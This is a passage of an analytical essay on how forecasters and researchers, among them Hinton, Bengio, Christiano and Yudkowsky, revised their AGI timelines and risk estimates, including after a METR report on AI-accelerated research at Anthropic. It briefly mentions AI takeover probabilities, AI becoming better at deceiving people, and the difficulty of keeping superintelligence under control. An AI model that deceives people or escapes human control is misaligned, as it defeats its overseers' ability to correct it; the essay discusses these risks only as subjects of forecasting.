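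Greenblatt recognised that the same data could support the opposite conclusion for 2033, since a year of progress at or above trend makes an imminent stall less likely. He judged that the absence of a jump mattered more. One reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap instead of as capable as possible. Later developments supported the reader's doubt. By March 2026, Cotra expected AI to pass the mark of two working weeks (80 hours) about a year before the date Greenblatt had implied.

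Metaculus has collected AGI forecasts from its users since 2020. Its criteria are precise but a little odd. The question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match a good student on the SAT mathematics section, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The one on general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with determined judges, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on the MMLU exams and on programming-interview problems.

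The crowd's median for the second question fell from around the middle of the century in 2020 to the early 2030s by 2023, then moved somewhat later in 2025. The model car requirement makes these dates harder to compare with Kokotajlo's, which concern intellectual work, because a forecaster might expect capable software but clumsy robots. Users also join and leave, so the crowd's date can change even if no individual forecaster's does.

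### The METR report

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which probably changed more published timelines than any other document that year. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

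The evidence that the public can check is weaker than that summary implies. METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed this and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

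Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They put the chance of AGI, as the group defines it, arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also announced shorter timelines in the same month as the update.

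The group calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is roughly what a doubling gives if AI accounts for four fifths of it. Less than three months earlier, the group's forecasting model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. An event that a forecaster considers that unlikely should lead to a large revision and raise doubts about the model.

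Lifland and colleagues applied Bayes' rule by keeping only the simulated futures in which the acceleration reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher then became February 2027. But this method relies on rare runs of a model that had just failed, and those runs may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations, which did not depend on most of the model, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The evidence therefore supports a date of roughly 2027 better than it supports February specifically.

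Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace of progress would take four to nine times as much research labour. Anthropic's models improve because of both better methods and more computing power, so for better methods alone to double the pace, they must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, methods improve with the square root of labour, so a twofold gain requires four times the labour and a threefold gain requires nine times.

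She raised this to about ten because each new discovery is harder than the last, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally, but it explains why she called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

### Whether they should have known

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of these revisions, but wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many of them looked like "people fixing their failure to update previously". He changed his own view only slightly after the report because he had already made the large changes. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that others were now overreacting.

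Some of the evidence had been public. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the documentation Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Kokotajlo's error seems to have come from his August inputs. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold coding uplift in April, but he used a twofold one because he thought employees exaggerate. He had good reason to discount their figure, but with the discount, his model could not easily produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found.

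The forecasters also have a reasonable defence, because outsiders had only the more reassuring version of Anthropic's estimate. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

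The public models alone are also consistent with a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at the old rate. Only the unreleased models showed that the acceleration had continued. A forecaster who distrusted a company's claims about its own product learned a lot when an outside evaluator supported them, while Mowshowitz, who had already believed the claims, learned little. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how much anyone should have trusted Anthropic.

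### Runs in one direction

Other forecasters reversed direction too, like the two members of the AI Futures Project. A chart posted online in April 2026 plots forecasters who had published at least two dated forecasts for roughly the same kind of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025 the Metaculus crowd, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart's maker had to guess at some of the ranges, treated somewhat different definitions as equivalent and rounded the forecasts to four dates, so the chart is more reliable for the direction of a revision than for its size.

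A long run of revisions in one direction can be a sign that a forecaster is reacting slowly to news. Kokotajlo's record contains eleven changes, with only two reversals of direction: four earlier, then four later, then three earlier. If each direction were as unpredictable as a coin toss, two or fewer reversals would occur about 5% of the time (56 of 1,024 cases). Lifland's record has a similar pattern, but it adds little evidence because the two men work together and read the same news.

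The runs are weak evidence that he spread out changes he could have made at once. A median can move later simply as time passes without the event happening, he may not have published small changes, and the milestone changed more than once.

A fixed-date probability avoids the problem of waiting. The longest series available is Lifland's chance of AGI by about 2036. In 2021 it was a little over 10%, and in July 2022 about 20%. His median of 2035 in mid-2024 implies about 50%, and he was back there in November 2025. Suppose the probability rose to 60% in between, when his median was 2031. Belief movement, the sum of the squared changes, is then

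0.10² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.12

On average, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty, but uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.25 over this period. Movement therefore exceeded the expected amount by 0.28, about three times his initial uncertainty.

One series of forecasts cannot show that Lifland reasoned badly. By the rule from Carlsmith's essay, a careful person who starts at 10% has up to a one-in-five chance of reaching 50% at some point. The two early figures are also for a different target, transformative AI. If Lifland did make an error, the test cannot show whether it was being too sceptical in 2021 or too easily impressed in 2024, because the excess would be the same.

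Forecasts that can be scored give better evidence of slow reaction, because measurements show which way the error went. Lifland underestimated MATH and MMLU scores in 2022, Cotra underestimated time horizons in 2026 and wrote "again" in her title, and Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. The 2025 revisions, however, suggest overreaction. Greenblatt cut his 2029 probability by two fifths after several months without a jump, and Kokotajlo moved his date back by over two years more than the passage of time explains. Much of that had reversed by the following spring. This fits the pattern Augenblick and his colleagues found in other settings, where people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones.

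Cotra, though well informed, reacted too slowly in her January forecast. She knew that growth might have sped up, and allowed for it by raising the trend's projection from just under 20 hours to 24. Todd admitted to the same habit. Forecasters who suspect that a trend has sped up but give the new trend little weight will keep forecasting too low, and will have to keep revising upward until they stop using the old trend.

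## Scientists and writers who came to expect faster progress or greater danger

Most people who change their minds about AI describe in an interview or essay what they used to think, what they think now and what happened in between, rather than publishing a series of dated forecasts. These accounts explain more than survey answers do, but they rely on the memory of someone who already holds the new view. Where an earlier statement survives, readers can compare it with the later recollection.

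### Two reversals by argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop the development of advanced AI, but he began by trying to speed it up. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first published as a teenager in 1996, he argued that people's only duty was to create something smarter than themselves, which could then deal with the remaining problems. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level. He thought this was too slow, because he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to build such an AI.

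Eliezer Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. He had been confident because he reasoned that if right and wrong are real, a sufficiently intelligent machine will discover them and act on them, and if they are not, nothing is lost whatever the machine does. Around 2000 he made what he thought was a small concession, that it might be prudent to have a fallback plan in case a machine could not work out the purpose of life by itself. Working on the plan led him to ask what such a machine would do instead, and over the next two or three years he concluded that it would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, however trivial or harmful. He wrote that he had changed his position one step at a time, conceding as little as possible at each.

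An old argument, not a new machine, prompted this change. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people who build a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Yudkowsky had worked on AI for several years before he took this point fully seriously.

He has since become more certain of the outcome and less certain of the date. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. But *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, gives no date. It allows that development could take another ten years or that a breakthrough could come tomorrow, and it disclaims any special knowledge. His confidence in the opposite conclusion in 1999 is a reason to demand strong arguments for his present certainty, though he is also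 one of the few people in the field who have publicly abandoned the founding idea of their own organisation.

Holden Karnofsky made the same change more slowly, as an outsider. In May 2012, when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which advised donors not to support Yudkowsky's organisation. His most discussed objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. Google Maps calculates and displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent version would drive the car. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like a tool, which would make it much safer. He also thought that the institute's disaster scenario required many separate assumptions to be true at once.

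In September 2016, Holden Karnofsky named the importance of AI risk as one of three issues on which he had changed his mind. By then he led the Open Philanthropy Project, which had made the subject a priority and estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within twenty years. He had once assumed that if the danger were serious, AI experts would be worried. After talking to many of them, he concluded that most had not examined the question closely, so he gave little weight to their lack of concern.

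That discovery was new to Karnofsky, although he could have made it in 2012 by asking. Some of the other evidence was recent. Neural networks had improved rapidly, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the case more carefully than anything available to Karnofsky earlier. But Yudkowsky had replied to the tool argument within weeks of the original essay. The people around Karnofsky had also changed. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two of its technical advisers on AI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as him. The Forecasting Research Institute later gave its sceptics Karnofsky's essays to read.

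### Hofstadter's older fear

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds could arise from mechanical parts. In it he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, as Deep Blue closed in on the championship, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence but kept his theory that real thinking needs a system that can loop back and reflect on itself.

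Hofstadter was still dismissive in June 2022, when he and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 absurd questions and reported the results in *The Economist*. When they asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

About a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought about it almost every day. He had once expected machines to need centuries to rival people, but now feared that they would soon far surpass humanity. As a theorist, he was most troubled that the new models produce each word by passing signals in one direction through the network, without the loops he had thought essential.

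Douglas Hofstadter had been alarmed about AI for at least nine years before the 2023 interview that reports described as a sceptic's sudden conversion. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opened her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told a room of engineers that he was terrified. A program by the composer David Cope had been writing convincing imitations of Chopin since the 1990s, and Hofstadter feared that creativity and feeling might turn out to be simple tricks. By 2023 he had changed his estimate of how soon machines would match human abilities, and perhaps his theory of thought.

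He also remained unimpressed by some of what the models wrote. In July 2023 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about GPT-4's attempt to explain in his voice why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found GPT-4's text hollow and quite unlike him.

### Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the research behind modern neural networks and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Two days later he estimated that they were 5 to 20 years away, "without much confidence".

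Hinton's memory of his earlier view is supported by a 2015 interview, in which he told Raffi Khatchadourian of the *New Yorker* that he did not expect such AI before 2070. That was 55 years off then and 47 years off in 2023, close to what he remembered. He was already making what is still his main argument for danger, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He has since revised his estimate of how soon the danger will come.

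Hinton gave two reasons for the revision. The first was that language models could do things he had not expected so soon. In 2022, for example, a Google model called PaLM explained why jokes were funny, which he had long treated as a sign of real understanding. The second came from his research on computers that, like brains, would use very little power. Comparing them with digital computers made him think that digital machines had an advantage he had underrated. A thousand copies of one digital model can each read different text and share what they learn by pooling the changes to their connections, which is much faster than people passing on knowledge a sentence at a time.

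PaLM was about a year old when Hinton spoke out. He already knew well that engineers had been training networks by pooling changes from many machines for about a decade, but he drew a new conclusion from it.

Hinton also made a well-known error in the other direction. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, saying it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and they were using AI as an assistant. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, so his forecast for the job failed even though the software improved. His forecasts for machine intelligence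 concern abilities, and forecasts of those have lately been more likely to be too late than too early.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast has changed less since 2023 than the tone of his remarks. In August 2025 he still called 5 to 20 years a reasonable bet for AGI, the same range he gave in 2023, so the implied dates moved from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045. Yet he was also saying that progress had been faster than he expected. His statement to CBS in April 2025, that there was a good chance of AGI arriving within ten years, fits that view better.

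In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction within thirty years from 10% to between 10% and 20%. That range already takes other people's views into account. Earlier in 2024 he had said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure because other people he respected were less worried. Hinton is unusual among forecasters in stating both his own judgement and the one he adjusted in light of his peers' opinions.

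In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, and said the idea had made him more optimistic. A mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one. But in December he told CNN that he was probably more worried than he had been in 2023, since AI had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. In January 2026 he told the BBC that it made him very sad that he had spent his life on something now so dangerous and that people were not taking the danger seriously enough.

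### Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, changed his public position in the same months as Hinton. Before ChatGPT, he had thought that machines as capable as people were a few decades to a century away. In August 2023 he wrote on his website that he was 95% confident of superhuman intelligence within 5 to 20 years. Hinton gave the same range, but with little confidence. The two are old friends and were discussing the subject at the time, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

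Bengio said he at first took comfort in ChatGPT's mistakes because they fit his own research on the step-by-step reasoning that neural networks lacked. Over the following winter he came to think that this gap might be the only large one left, and that companies could close it within years. In April 2023 he wrote that a year earlier he would probably not have signed a public letter calling for a pause.

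He also wrote that it was painful to consider that his life's work might do great harm, and that he thought researchers naturally push such thoughts away. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he should have seen the danger much earlier. He had come across the arguments through students and reading before ChatGPT, but had wanted to feel good about his work. He named two turning points, ChatGPT and the thought that his grandson might not have a life in twenty years.

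Bengio says that emotion had kept him from taking a known argument seriously, and that a stronger emotion, prompted by his grandchild, removed the obstacle. If he is right, his feelings explain why he changed his mind in 2023 instead of 2019, while the argument and ChatGPT explain the view he reached. This would answer the objection that a grandchild is not evidence about AI, but nobody, including Bengio, can check whether his account is true.

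Bengio's view has softened more than Hinton's. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. This system would explain and predict without goals of its own, and could veto dangerous actions by other AI systems. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because he now saw a technical solution. He did not say that AI would come later, and he continued to lead the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by about thirty governments.

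Bengio's Scientist AI is much like Karnofsky's tool. In 2012 Karnofsky thought the danger was small because developers would naturally build systems that only give answers. Bengio thinks developers are building agents instead, which makes the danger large, and that somebody must deliberately build systems that only give answers. He runs the organisation whose method gives him hope, so his optimism needs outside confirmation more than his alarm did.

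### November 2026

Paul Christiano invented much of the training method that turned language models into usable assistants, and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He had always taken the risks of AI seriously. In April 2023 he published an estimate that there was a 22% chance AI would eventually take over. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had a 15% chance of being able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that would capture most of the sun's energy) by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040.

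He returned to Patel's podcast in November 2026. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. His chance for 2030 must therefore be at least a third, more than twice the 15% he gave in 2023. By Carlsmith's rule, a careful forecaster at 15% should have expected a rise this large less than half the time, so its size does not suggest carelessness.

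The figures that circulated afterwards rest on different assumptions. The 10% figure assumes developers take some precautions, and Christiano said the risk would be significantly higher if they race ahead. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) puts the risk over the next three years at about 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. These figures are consistent. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and an unprepared world would have a 50% chance of losing control of it, the risk for that year is about 17%.

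According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano attributed his change of view to results only weeks old. He cited METR's report on Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He was also worried because he thought no current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Very unsophisticated intruders, he said, had recently got far enough into both companies' systems to take most of their research on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival state could therefore steal its methods and continue. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better, which he thought would take at least several months.

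Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee, but he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Outsiders can check the mathematical results he cited, but not most of the evidence behind METR's report, which Anthropic redacted. Readers also cannot tell whether private information affected how much weight he gave each reason.

The revision also affects Christiano's long dispute with Yudkowsky, which led to their forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2018 Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy gradually, and that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double. Superintelligence in 2027 would leave almost no time for the four-year doubling to come first, so his new forecast gives much more weight to the sudden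 change that Yudkowsky expected.

Patel's own change was larger because he had started with a later forecast. In July 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast that AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. The month before, he had argued in an essay that language models could not learn on the job as employees do, and that this would keep them from doing most office work for years. On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

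If the chance is the same every year, a 60% probability by 2040 implies about 25% by 2030, so Patel has at least doubled his probability in sixteen months. He attributes the increase to the last three of those months, including events that had only just happened. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models trained on so much text had never made a discovery by connecting ideas from different fields. By October 2026 models were doing this in mathematics, and one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel also cited METR's report and OpenAI figures on its own researchers. Over one summer, the top tenth of AI users among them went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000.

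Most of Patel's forecast depends on his argument that AI's progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research. He accepts the objection, which he quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord, that AI has shown very little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields, but he answers that AI research doesn't need much of that. Mathematicians want to understand, he argues, while AI companies want any recipe that makes training work better, so persistence and a wide knowledge of existing methods help a great deal. This is plausible for improvements that researchers can test quickly, but less so for those that take a very large and expensive training run to confirm, because they can't be checked in hours as a proof can.

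Patel still thinks that the models' weak learning makes them less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he told a reader that he had spent a year and a half making that argument. But he now believes that AI research can be automated despite this weakness, and that the resulting systems will overcome it.

### Which reasons were new

| Person | View changed | Main reasons given | How long each had been available |
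|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | About 2000–2003 | Intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Four decades |
| Karnofsky | 2012–2016 | Experts had not studied the risk; better arguments; progress in neural networks | Partly since 2012, partly new |
| Hofstadter | 2022–2023 | What ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do | Months |
| Hinton | Early 2023 | Abilities of language models; digital copies can pool what they learn | A year; a decade or more |
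| Bengio | Winter of 2022–23 | ChatGPT; facing an argument he had avoided | Months; years |
| Christiano | Autumn 2026 | Mathematical results; METR's report; poor security | Weeks |
| Patel | August to November 2026 | Mathematical results; METR's report; company data | Weeks to months |

These scientists and writers mostly changed their timelines because of new results and their views of the danger because of old arguments. Hinton, Christiano and Patel revised their timelines after seeing machines do something they had not done before. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky revised their estimates of the danger after giving more weight to reasoning that had been in print for some time. Bengio revised both at once. This pattern is roughly what one would expect, because a new model shows directly how capable machines have become but gives little evidence about whether people could control a much stronger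 one. Security failures do give some evidence about control, and Christiano cited them.

An old argument can be a good reason to change one's mind if the person had not understood it or had dismissed it on a false assumption. Karnofsky can name his false assumption, whereas Bengio can name only a reluctance, which makes Bengio's change of mind harder to assess, though no less likely to be right.

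Hofstadter relied most on direct experience of a system, and such impressions can mislead. His 2022 questions were designed to make GPT-3 look foolish, and his later conversations impressed him, but neither measured a system's abilities. Christiano and Patel, within four days of each other, cited mathematical results that other people can examine and the same outside evaluator's report.

Agreement of that kind should count as roughly one piece of evidence, even as more people come to share it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when the interview appeared. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that it had pushed him further because Christiano's record gives his words considerable weight. Trusting a well-informed person is reasonable, but treating Christiano, Patel and Häggström as three confirmations would count METR's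 report and the autumn's mathematics three times.

### What people can report about their own reasons

Psychologists have found that people are bad at identifying the causes of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. They said they had chosen based on quality, which is a plausible reason for choosing stockings. A scientist explaining a change of mind about AI will likewise tend to name a research result, whether or not it caused the change.

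People's memories of their earlier opinions are also unreliable. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked American high-school students for their views on busing pupils between schools to end segregation, then had a persuasive speaker change those views. When asked what they had thought before, the students remembered views close to their new ones. People who have changed their minds may therefore understate how much their views changed.

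Patel recalls that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But his July 2025 forecast implies an even chance of AGI only by around 2036 or 2037, and presumably superintelligence no sooner. He may have shortened his timeline in between, or his memory may have shifted toward his present view. Todd avoided relying on memory by comparing the numbers in an archived copy of his March 2025 article with what had happened since. He had remembered critics accusing him of believing company hype, but found that he had underestimated the pace of progress.

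The influences people leave out may matter as much as the ones they name. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working through much of the essay with him, but didn't list him among the reasons his views changed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks surroundings explain a good deal. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco and its AI companies amplifies any worry about AI, and he recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. His point applies best to company employees and much less well to Hofstadter, who works in Indiana.

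The cases that reach the public are also a biased selection, because editors rarely commission articles about researchers who moved a forecast by three years or had been about right. In November 2026 Defense One, a news site about the US military, published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on experts who think superintelligence could come as early as the following year. The headline attracts readers with a confession, without naming who made it. The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar confession. He had written in 2015 that concern about AI was distracting the effective altruism movement from helping the poor, and in *The AI people have been right a lot* he calls it extremely obvious that he was mistaken.

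The size of the field makes this problem worse. The 2023 survey of AI researchers went to about 20,000 people. If only one in a hundred of them had become much more alarmed that year for no good reason, there would have been 200 sincere conversions to report. Seven striking stories could therefore appear with almost any amount of change in the field. The survey's finding that the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence had shortened by a third is better evidence that many researchers changed their views. The individual cases are useful mainly for the reasons people gave, which readers can judge without trusting those people.

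## Sceptics who held their view or moved, and people who became less worried

Some people saw the same evidence as the converts and kept their opinion, while others became less worried. Several in both groups have published dates or bet money on their views, so anyone can check their predictions as strictly as the converts'.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. They covered self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. For most, he gave a year before which something would not happen, and for a few he also gave a year by which it would.

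Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his 2018 predictions had held up well, though he had been a little too optimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, posted in mid-2026, he settled seven more predictions early. He had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also said that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and he knew of no solid demonstration of a robot helping with even one of these tasks.

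A "no earlier than" date is a lenient test for a sceptic. If Brooks says a robot will arrive no earlier than 2028 and it arrives in 2060, his prediction is still correct. His clearest misses were predictions that also gave a latest date. He expected tourists to be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but neither company in that business will manage it.

Brooks grades his prediction about language models generously. In 2018 he predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be, and his own account of how they work makes clear that they are deep learning. He grades his taxi prediction more strictly. He predicted that fifty big American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he meant taxis that need no human help. Waymo's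 cars carry passengers without a driver, but remote staff advise them and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Brooks now counts Waymo's service anyway, and his prediction still looks safe, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026.

His best argument is that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they all move at the same one. AI's small effect on employment so far fits this well. But his 2018 list includes almost nothing about software that writes code or proves theorems, where other forecasters underestimated progress, so his good record on robots and cars is not evidence against fast progress in those areas.

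### Gary Marcus's bets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is probably the best-known critic of language models. In 2022, after Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) set out the terms in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five tasks, including explaining a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Other people added money to bring the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. He might have won, since Metaculus users later gave a 96% chance that AI would meet more than two of Marcus's proposed tests before 2030.

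In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, took up Marcus's offer of a bet, wagering that AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage would give $20,000 to charity if he lost, and Marcus would give $2,000 if he lost. At those stakes, Brundage's side of the bet makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure that AI will succeed. In January 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

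The bet has a year to run. Ordinary adults or experts can do six of the tasks. The other four are writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating any written proof into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI does all six easier tasks, it must also do two of the harder ones for Brundage to win. Translating proofs now looks achievable, so the result may depend on how the judges rate a book, a screenplay or a discovery.

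At the end of 2025 Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for that year as correct, including that AGI would not arrive and that AI agents would be unreliable. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* supports him on agents, describing one that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. But Marcus scored the predictions himself, and a claim such as "the economics look dubious" sets no threshold for being wrong. For 2026 he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble.

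His predictions about mathematics have fared worst. Marcus (2023) argued in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* that language models would not truly understand multiplication however much data they trained on. According to Todd, Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy". Schmidt kept to his view, and that December The Harvard Crimson (2025) quoted him as saying that many people expected AI mathematicians within a year. In July 2026 an AI model resolved a problem that had been open since 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the answer by the next morning. The Navier–Stokes result came in September, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude.

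Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI's October results might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no value outside mathematics. He said OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which. In November he settled on a comparison with Deep Blue's chess victory, which amazed people but changed little else. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) gives good reasons for caution. Alpöge guided the work for months, and the proof runs to 250,000 pages. It also relied on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already put into checkable form, and medicine and business have no comparable library.

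He also says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. That prediction has held, but it makes his dismissal of Schmidt harder to excuse, because someone who expected mathematics to gain most should have taken a bold forecast about it seriously. The Deep Blue comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models now proving theorems also write software.

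### LeCun and Mitchell

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has shortened his timeline for human-level AI without changing his view of what it requires. He holds that a system trained mainly on text cannot reach human-level intelligence, because it never learns how the physical world behaves. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. By October 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", with a substantial chance that it would take far longer. In March 2025 he said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI within two years. He left Meta late that year to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what happens next in an environment. In January 2026 he still called language models a dead end for reaching superintelligence.

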